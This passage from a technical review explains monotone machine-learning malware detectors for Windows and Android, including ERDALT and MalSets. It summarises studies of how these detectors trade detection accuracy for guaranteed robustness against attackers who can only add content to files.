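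Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured both effects on Windows files. They trained linear detectors on two million files, using the presence or absence of six-byte sequences as features. A white-box attacker who added the 41 sequences that counted most strongly as benign evidence evaded the ordinary detector every time. The attacker never evaded the detector without negative weights, but that detector caught only 88.5% of the malware in unaltered files, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary one. It also had few non-zero weights, since training pushes the weights of benign features to zero. Demontis and colleagues had found that sparse linear detectors are the easiest to evade, but this result shows that this need not be true when the attacker can only add.

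A deep network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and the output of each unit never decreases as its input increases. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* tested such a network on Drebin features. The network completely withstood Grosse and colleagues' attack, but its false positive rate was 0.75% instead of 0.21%. Herzog and colleagues measured a much larger loss of performance on newer Android apps.

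### Monotone trees on Windows files

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, used boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. At every split, the training software ensures that the branch for the higher feature value never leads to a lower output. Each tree is therefore monotone, and so is their sum. Such trees can learn that two features are more suspicious together than apart, but not that one feature offsets the suspicion raised by another.

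The guarantee depends on which way an attacker can change each feature. Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of features to see what an attacker could easily change without breaking the malware. They dropped features that an attacker can switch both on and off, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept those that an attacker can easily change in only one direction, or not at all. This left 8 categories and about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

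Incer and colleagues first had to rewrite some features. An attacker can strip a digital signature from a program but can hardly obtain one from a trusted company, so the signature feature is 1 if the signature is missing and 0 if it is present. Each packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, had its own feature. Swapping one packer for another would have switched a feature off, so they merged these features into one for the use of any packer. They also turned counts into yes/no features such as "opened at least 32 files".

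These decisions rest on judgement. The paper describes removing a file access as "not trivial", which does not mean impossible. The aim was to make evasion harder, and the paper reports no simulated attack.

The data came from VirusTotal scans of 1.1 million programs between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, the team trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware on average at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The monotone detector caught about one sixth less malware than the ordinary one, and the gap ranged from 8 points on one date to 20 on another. The monotone detector also had only half the features, so it is unknown how much of the loss came from the missing features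 and how much from the constraint.

Running both detectors and counting a file as malware if either flags it recovers much of the loss. On one test date, this combination caught 73% of malware, about as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector accounted for 56 of those points, and no permitted change to the files can undo its detections. The other 17 points have no such guarantee. The monotone detector caught 61.6% on its own that day, but it caught less in the combination because it had to run at a stricter threshold to leave room for the ordinary detector's false alarms.

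In late 2018, Microsoft added monotone linear models to its Defender antivirus service. They run beside ordinary classifiers because they detect less malware overall. Microsoft reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught. Microsoft's example is LockerGoga, ransomware that carried a valid digital signature. Some malware groups obtain such signatures by impersonating registered businesses. Incer and colleagues accepted only signers they had checked by hand, which would exclude a newly invented company but not malware signed with a stolen key.

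### Ordering programs by what an attacker can do

Incer and colleagues argued feature by feature, whereas *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, by Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, starts from whole programs. Let $M$ be the set of changes an attacker can make. In their notation, $P \preceq_M P'$ means that the attacker can turn program $P$ into program $P'$ by some sequence of changes from $M$. Many pairs of programs have no order, because neither can become the other. Some pairs are ordered both ways, because the attacker can make a change and undo it.

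With $\phi$ as the step that extracts the features and $\tau$ as the threshold, a detector $f$ is robust if

$$P \preceq_M P' \;\text{ and }\; f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau$$

The definition sets no budget, so it covers a thousand changes as well as one. Two properties together are enough to satisfy it. The extraction must be monotone, meaning that no change in $M$ lowers any feature, and the classifier must be monotone too. Then

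$$P \preceq_M P' \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(P) \le \phi(P') \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(P)) \le f(\phi(P'))$$

and a score that had reached the threshold stays there. If an attacker can make a change and undo it, monotone features must have the same values before and after, so they cannot register the change at all.

Conversely, every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on transformed features. The transformation can replace all of a program's features with one number, the detector's verdict, which is 1 for malware and 0 for benign. Because the detector is robust, no change in $M$ can turn a 1 into a 0, so this number is a monotone feature. A classifier that flags every program with a 1 is also monotone and gives the same verdicts as the original detector.

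The published proof uses the detector's score where this version uses the verdict. It assumes that a robust detector's score never falls under the attacker's changes, but the definition of robustness does not require that, since a score could drop from 5 to 3 and still be above a threshold of 1. Using the verdict closes this gap. Herzog and colleagues cite the result as proof that robustness to additions requires a score that never decreases, but it only requires that a malicious verdict stay malicious.

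The converse does not help find the transformation, because its construction starts from a robust detector. But it shows that, with the right features, limiting the search to monotone classifiers rules out no robust detector. The 13 points that Incer and colleagues lost are therefore specific to one set of features and one kind of model, and better features could reduce the loss.

### Why the feature extractor matters

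A monotone classifier gives no guarantee against added content if that content can lower a feature, because the first step of the proof is that additions never lower one. Suppose that 200 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a value that is common in malware. A histogram that records shares gives this value 20%. If an attacker adds 1,000 bytes with other values, the count stays at 200 but the share falls to 10%, and a monotone classifier that treats a high share as suspicious lowers its score.

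Drebin's yes/no features meet the condition, because adding to an app doesn't remove the strings already in it. Dividing each feature by the number of features in the app would violate the condition.

Fleshman and colleagues also gave non-negative weights to MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, and attacked 1,000 malicious files by adding an unused section to each. After the attack, 95.4% of the files evaded the ordinary network and 0.6% evaded the non-negative one. They had expected none to evade the non-negative network. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special padding value. The malicious training files were shorter on average than the benign ones, so the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Adding content to a file left less padding and lowered the score, and random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues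 suggest fixing the padding's internal representation at zero, so that it cannot count as evidence.

### ERDALT: learning the transformation from attacks

If two system functions do the same job, an attacker can also replace a call to one with a call to the other. One count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, so neither count is safe, but their sum does not change. Gimenez and colleagues' framework, ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation), is designed to learn such combinations.

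It puts a linear layer $L$, with no constant and no activation, in front of a monotone network. Training uses pairs of original and attacked files. The difference $\delta$ between their features shows what a change does, and a penalty pushes the layer towards $L(\delta) \ge 0$ for all these differences. If the attacker makes $n$ changes with effects $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, then

$$L(\phi(P')) - L(\phi(P)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\delta_i) \ge 0$$

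because a linear layer treats a sum as the sum of its parts. The monotone network's score therefore cannot fall.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible differences and that training has covered all of them. Proportions violate this assumption, since adding the same bytes changes the histogram of a small file more than that of a large one. A penalty only discourages negative values, so a guarantee would require checking the layer after training. When the changes come from examples, Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as "not certifiably robust but only empirically robust".

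They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows files, and tested on 4,611 benign files and 55,000 malicious ones from families not in the training data. They then ran eight black-box attacks for up to 60 seconds each on 200 detected malicious files. EMBER is a public feature set for Windows files that includes histograms. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%.

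| Detector | Features | AUC | Files that withstood all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER, without features that sample attacks lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER, without features that sample attacks lowered | 86.7% | 100% |
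| Ordinary network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |

On the EMBER features, the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one, which is consistent with the histogram argument. ERDALT cut evasive files from 36 to 8 out of 200. The linear layer without the monotone constraint let 18 files through, so both parts of ERDALT contributed.

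However, a simpler method had a higher AUC than ERDALT and no evasions. It trained a random forest only on the features that never decreased in 1,033 sample attacks. Neither the forest nor the ordinary network that had no evasions with the 40 hand-picked features has a proof of robustness. The attacks were too weak to reveal the difference between a detector with a guarantee and one that happened to resist them. The study also reports no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, and AUC includes thresholds with too many false alarms to be useful.

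### Conditions of the guarantee

A monotone detector's guarantee covers only changes that lower no feature, which in practice mostly means additions. Removing or hiding a malicious feature can still lower the score. Herzog and colleagues regard removing such features from a working app as an open problem, but Demontis and colleagues had already found that encrypting an app's classes reduced detection. Incer and colleagues' detector is less exposed to encryption because many of its features come from running the program. Gimenez and colleagues chose their 40 features for an attacker without the malware's source code, and an attacker who has the code can remove more features.

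The extractor must also stay the same and process the altered file as it did the original. An extractor that stops reading at a fixed length can fail to do this, because added content may push original content past the cutoff.

The guarantee applies only to malware that the detector flags before the attacker adds anything. In Incer and colleagues' tests, 38% of the malware went undetected without any modification. This share grows as malware evolves. The monotone detector they trained on scans up to March 2013 caught 57% of the malware in the scans that followed. In scans from June 2014, it caught 44% and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the benign files.

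## A 2026 comparison of linear, tree, deep and monotone detectors

Monotone detectors lost a lot of accuracy on Windows files, but those tests used different programs, features and attackers from the Android studies. In November 2026, Herzog and colleagues compared all the main types of detector on the same Android apps. They tested twelve existing detectors, monotone versions of some of them, and a new monotone design called MalSets. Every detector went through the same monthly retraining and faced the same five attackers, who could only add content, with at most 100 insertions per app.

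### The apps and the monthly retraining

The 224,965 apps come from Google Play and cover 2021 to 2024. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) designed this collection, Hypercube, in *Beyond the TESSERACT* after finding that the same five detectors consistently scored higher on APIGraph, which the Rubik study also used, than on another popular dataset from the same years. APIGraph took its benign apps from Google Play and its malware from a separate archive, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising where an app came from. It also counted an app as malware only if 15 scanners flagged it, which probably left out many hard cases.

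Hypercube's apps all come from one market and are dated by upload. An app counts as malware if at least two VirusTotal scanners flag it. There are about nine benign apps for each malicious one, and this mix lowers scores considerably. When Chow and colleagues sampled apps from 2021 to 2023, Drebin's F1 score averaged 59% over time with 42% malware and 43% with 10% malware.

Herzog and colleagues trained every detector on the apps from 2021 and tuned it on the first half of 2022. They report results for the following 30 months. Each month, they retrained each detector with the true labels of the 400 apps, out of roughly 4,700, that it had classified with the least certainty. The twelve existing detectors used the same list of 10,000 Drebin features, fixed at the end of 2021.

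Even with this help, performance fell steeply over time. MalSets had an F1 score of 76.9% in the tuning months and 38.4% in the test period. The deep network HCC's score fell from about 78% to 38.1%. Tuning on the earlier months inflates the scores for those months a little, but temporal drift probably explains most of the decline.

The choice of labels and dates can matter more than the choice of detector. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reported an average F1 of 77.4% for its detector on an earlier release of Hypercube, also with 400 new labels a month. Herzog and colleagues measured 43.6% for the same design. The earlier test required four scanner alarms instead of two to label an app as malware, started right after the training year and ended in 2023.

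### How summing hides malicious evidence

Herzog and colleagues trace the weakness of linear models and MLPs to the sum that both start with. To show that an MLP works this way, they rebuilt a trained DeepDrebin network as a model that handles each feature separately and then sums the outputs. The rebuilt model gave exactly the same results without retraining.

A sum can lose evidence in two ways. In cancellation, a benign feature's negative number offsets a malicious feature's positive one. In accumulation, many small contributions from benign features together outweigh the malicious evidence, even if nothing has cancelled it.

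In DeepDrebin, the first-hidden-layer units whose higher values raise the malware score on average were active 28% of the time before the attack and 13% afterwards. The units whose higher values lower the score on average went from 18% to 29%. All 109 apps in this analysis were detected before the attack and evaded detection afterwards.

Summing features cannot be the whole explanation, because the white-box attacker also evaded every tree detector without a monotone constraint, and decision trees test one feature at a time rather than adding them up. In all these detectors, the presence of some features can lower the malware score. Replacing the sum limits how much an added feature can lower the score, but only a monotone constraint prevents it from lowering the score at all.

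### How MalSets works

MalSets scores an app in five steps:

1. It takes all the strings that Drebin extracts from the app, with no fixed list.
2. A general text encoder, a model that represents text as numbers, turns each string into 3,072 numbers. The encoder does not change during training, and it can process strings that first appear years later.
3. A small network converts each string's numbers into 200 values, none of them negative. It processes every string separately.
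4. For each of the 200 positions, or channels, MalSets keeps the largest value that any string in the app produced.
5. The malware score is a weighted sum of these 200 maxima plus a constant, and none of the weights is negative.

An invented example with two channels shows why steps 4 and 5 are both needed. The first channel responds to malicious strings and the second to benign ones. A malicious app has a value of 2.0 in the first channel and 0 in the second, and an attacker adds two benign strings. Their raw values are −1.5 in the first channel, and 0.4 and 0.5 in the second. The final layer subtracts a constant of 1, and the app counts as malware if its score is at least 0.

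| Detector | Weights of the two channels | Channels after the additions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 and −4 | 0 and 0.9 | 1.0 | −4.6 |
| Maximum | 1 and −4 | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Maximum, no negative weights | 1 and 0.2 | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With the sum, the first channel drops to −1.0, which the network clips to 0, while the second channel accumulates. The maximum preserves all the malicious evidence, but the second channel still rises, and its negative weight pulls the score below zero. If the weights are non-negative, a rising channel can never lower the score, so the detector is monotone.

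The network in step 3 can use negative weights internally because it processes one string at a time, so added strings cannot affect its output for the original ones. A summing network cannot safely do this. When Herzog and colleagues removed the negative weights from only DeepDrebin's last layer, its F1 fell from 37.5% to 17.5% and the white-box attacker still evaded it every time.

The next table shows the changes from DeepDrebin to MalSets one at a time. The random attacker knows which features the detector uses, but not the model.

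| Version | F1 without attack | White-box attack success | Random attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 100% | 76.8% |
| Sum, with a new network and new training settings | 40.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Maximum instead of the sum | 45.7% | 99.5% | 77.4% |
| Text encoder for the same 10,000 strings | 42.9% | 97.1% | 63.7% |
| Text encoder for all strings | 48.1% | 96.5% | 54.1% |
| No negative weights in the last layer (MalSets) | 38.4% | 0% | 0% |

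Taking the maximum improved detection by almost five points but barely slowed the white-box attacker. The guarantee comes entirely from the last change. A version of MalSets that sums the 200 values instead of taking the maximum was never evaded either, because non-negative values cannot cancel each other out. Its F1 was 36.3%, two points lower than with the maximum.

The text encoder contributes less than its size suggests. It lowered the F1 score on the same 10,000 strings, but the gain came from using every string. Herzog and colleagues also tried much simpler encoders on the unconstrained version. One that only records which short character sequences a string contains reached 49.1%, against 48.1% for the large encoder. The large encoder dates from 2024, so its training text might have included strings from the test period. The simpler encoders are older than the dataset, so this objection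 doesn't apply to them.

### Results without retraining on attacked apps

The five attackers inserted pieces of benign code from a stock of 33,280 that earlier transplantation studies had collected. A blind random attacker knew nothing about the features, and the informed one in the table above chose only pieces that would change the features the detector used. Two query-based attackers, EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero, could also see the detector's score. The white-box attacker, from Pierazzi and colleagues, knew the whole model. Every month, the attackers targeted the malware that the current detector had caught, and the altered apps did not enter its training data.

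| Detector | Type | F1 without attack | White-box attack success | Informed random attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | linear | 30.5% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Sec-SVM | linear, capped weights | 26.9% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Monotone Drebin | linear, no negative weights | 23.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | trees | 38.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 38.1% | 100% | 96.0% |
| LSE-Forest | trees built for easy verification | 24.2% | 100% | 97.8% |
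| Monotone boosted trees | trees | 23.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin | deep | 37.5% | 100% | 76.8% |
| MalCertain | deep, with a second model that corrects doubtful verdicts | 29.9% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| RAMDA | deep, with an autoencoder | 36.3% | 64.4% | 15.3% |
| HCC | deep | 38.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| TIF | deep, trained for stability over time | 39.6% | 100% | 90.2% |
| DRMD | deep, trained by reward | 43.6% | 100% | 97.0% |
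| Monotone DeepDrebin | deep, no negative weights | 13.1% | 0% | 0% |
| MalSets without the constraint | maximum over all strings | 48.1% | 96.5% | 54.1% |
| MalSets | maximum, monotone | 38.4% | 0% | 0% |

Capping the weights did not protect Sec-SVM here. Even the informed random attacker evaded it slightly more often than it evaded the ordinary SVM. The random attacker in the REPLICANT study found Sec-SVM harder to evade than the SVM, but had only twenty attempts per app. A hundred insertions are more than enough to overcome the cap.

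A detector that is never evaded may not be useful. Because 9.5% of the apps in the test period are malware, flagging every app would give an F1 score of about 17%. Monotone DeepDrebin scores lower, at 13.1%, and monotone Drebin and the monotone trees score only moderately higher, at about 24%.

Without an attack, MalSets had a higher F1 score than ten of the twelve existing detectors. It led three of those, the random forest, HCC and LightGBM, by 0.3 points or less, and its own score varied by about one point between training runs, so it effectively matched them. DRMD was clearly better than MalSets, by about five points.

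An F1 score of 38.4% is low for practical use. With this share of malware, a detector with that score could catch 24% of malware with no false alarms, or 38% of malware while wrongly flagging about 6.5% of benign apps.

RAMDA is the only detector without a monotone constraint that withstood a substantial share of the white-box attacks. It pairs a classifier with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an app's features and tries to reconstruct them. According to Chow and colleagues, RAMDA flags an app if the classifier judges it malicious or if the autoencoder reconstructs its features too poorly. An attacker must therefore add code that makes the app look benign without making its combination of features unusual. PAD's adversary detector has a similar purpose.

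This robustness may be limited. In the REPLICANT study, which used largely the same apps, even random additions usually evaded RAMDA. Herzog and colleagues re-implemented RAMDA with 10,000 features instead of its original 379, and each time they trained it, they reset its threshold to flag 1% of the benign training apps. These changes may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

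RAMDA may also simply flag more apps. In the analysis of hidden units under attack, RAMDA detected 466 malicious apps and DeepDrebin 109. If both counts come from the same set of malware, RAMDA caught about four times as many, and because its F1 score was slightly lower, it must also have raised far more false alarms. A comparison at the same false positive rate would settle the question.

### When attacked apps enter the training data

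A deployed detector would eventually train on some apps altered by attackers. Herzog and colleagues simulated this by letting the white-box attacker alter malware every month from January 2022. The altered apps replaced the originals among the candidates for labelling. In one version, the attacker stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as benign. In the other, the attacker continued until the detector's confidence was also high enough that the app would probably not be selected for labelling.

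| Detector | F1 without attack | F1, attacker stops at the threshold | Attack success | F1, attacker also avoids labelling | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9% | 5.5% | 85.8% | 3.4% | 90.0% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 7.5% | 79.6% | 7.1% | 72.7% |
| HCC | 38.1% | 7.2% | 82.9% | 2.8% | 90.9% |
| TIF | 39.6% | 1.9% | 96.7% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
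| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 17.4% | 55.4% | 17.7% | 49.5% |
| RAMDA | 36.3% | 25.2% | 36.2% | 25.8% | 34.4% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 34.1% | 20.7% |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1% | 36.7% | 24.5% | 30.3% | 24.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 0% |

MalSets keeps exactly the same score because the attacker cannot lower it, and so has no reason to alter the apps.

Some of the others recovered because the monthly labels worked as adversarial training. An attacker who stops modifying an app just past the threshold leaves it where the detector is least certain, and the least certain apps are sent for labelling. Retraining on those labels teaches the detector to classify this mixture of benign and malicious features as malware. This helps linear models little, probably because of their limited capacity, which Bostani and colleagues blamed for the poor results of their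 hardened SVM.

Depth alone is not enough for a detector to recover well, as HCC and TIF show. The detectors that recovered best also concentrate on recent apps. DRMD is trained with a reward for each correct verdict and a penalty for each wrong one, both ten times as large for malware and larger for newer apps. In this comparison, it retrained each month on its newest 5,000 labels, so at 400 labels a month it would have dropped all the apps from 2021 after about a year. The unconstrained MalSets retrained on only the 400 new labels, while DeepDrebin retrained on all its labels, most of them for unaltered apps from 2021.

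This explanation is plausible but unproven, because each existing detector kept its own retraining method, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of recent data from the effect of the design.

Hiding from the labelling process did not reliably help the attacker. HCC and the unconstrained MalSets, whose F1 fell by another six points, did worse, but DRMD and DeepDrebin did slightly better than before.

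### What ignoring benign evidence costs

Without benign evidence, MalSets lost 20% of its unconstrained version's F1 score. Monotone Drebin lost 23%, the monotone trees 37% and monotone DeepDrebin 65%. MalSets therefore lost nearly as large a share as Drebin, the linear model, and scored higher mainly because its unconstrained F1 was 48.1%, compared with 30.5% for Drebin.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a monotone detector that flags a malicious app must also flag every benign app that has all of its features. How often this happens depends on the feature list. Suppose a malicious app has features A, B and C, and a benign app has A, B and D. The detector can flag the malicious app without flagging the benign one only if the list includes C.

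Herzog and colleagues counted how often some benign app contains all the visible features of a malicious one. Longer lists make this rarer:

| Strings the detector can read | Malware that no monotone detector can separate from benign apps | F1 of monotone trees | F1 of the monotone maximum network with text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% | 23.9% | 35.0% |
| 100,000 | 14% | 28.2% | 38.6% |
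| All | 3% | not applicable | 38.4% |

Using all the strings instead of 100,000 cut the inseparable share from 14% to 3% but did not improve the F1 score. One likely reason is that many of the extra strings are names or addresses that occur in a single app. Such a string separates its app from every other but does not indicate whether the app is malicious. The 3% is therefore a lower limit on a monotone detector's errors, and a real one will make many more.

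The text encoder was not essential for the monotone detector either. A version without it, which learned its own numbers for each of 100,000 listed strings, reached 40.5%, two points more than MalSets. Reading all the strings did improve the detector's confidence estimates. Herzog and colleagues measure these with a score that is lower when errors are concentrated among the verdicts the detector is least sure of. MalSets scored 6.7 and the version without the encoder 8.6, but the unconstrained MalSets did better than both, at 4.2. Confidence estimates matter because they determine which apps the analysts label.

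Three other monotone designs for the last layer can represent more complex relationships between channels, but they did not help, scoring between 36.4% and 38.5%.

Whether the guarantee is worth ten points of F1 depends on the share of malware that attackers alter. If the unconstrained version's F1 fell linearly as that share grew, that version would stay ahead of MalSets until attackers had altered about 21% of the malware, provided none of the altered apps entered training. With retraining on attacked apps, the break-even point would be about 85% if attackers stopped at the threshold, and 54% if they also avoided labelling. These are rough estimates from the two ends of each range, and they assume white-box attackers, who know every detail of the model. Weaker attackers would raise all three break-even points.

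### Limits of the comparison

The results come from one dataset, Hypercube, which Herzog and colleagues chose because they know of no comparable collection for other app markets. Closely matched detectors may therefore rank differently on other apps. In *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared twelve detectors on 221,310 apps from 2011 to 2020 and found that many recent ones performed about equally well under identical conditions. These detectors also remained vulnerable to attacks.

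Herzog and colleagues also never built the modified apps, but calculated the result of each insertion from its previously measured effect on the features. This probably overstates the danger for the detectors without a guarantee, since many of the transplanted apps that Scano and colleagues ran no longer behaved like the originals. It doesn't affect the 0% for the monotone detectors, because their guarantee holds for any added strings, whether or not the finished app would work.

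The comparison leaves out attacks that remove or disguise malicious features. MalSets might be more exposed to them than a detector that sums over features, because at most 200 strings, one per channel, determine an app's score. Removing one of these strings lowers its channel to the next-highest value. Sec-SVM, by contrast, is designed to spread the evidence over many features. No published test compares the two under removal.

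The comparison also excludes poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. For example, an attacker could publish harmless apps that contain many strings typical of malware. Once analysts had labelled these apps benign, the retrained detector would treat those strings as weaker evidence of malware. Herzog and colleagues name this as a risk for MalSets and leave it to future work.

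Finally, the team was testing its own design, but it tuned the existing detectors with some care. It found settings for DeepDrebin and RAMDA that scored six and seven points higher in the tuning months than the published ones. Two of its members also had a stake in the strongest competitors, as McFadden led the work on DRMD and Cavallaro co-wrote the paper on TIF. However, MalSets had its own training settings, and its F1 in the tuning months fell from 76.9% to 65.8% when the team trained it with DeepDrebin's settings instead. Part of the gap between MalSets and the older detectors may therefore come from how the team trained it. The zero evasions follow from the design and do not depend on tuning.
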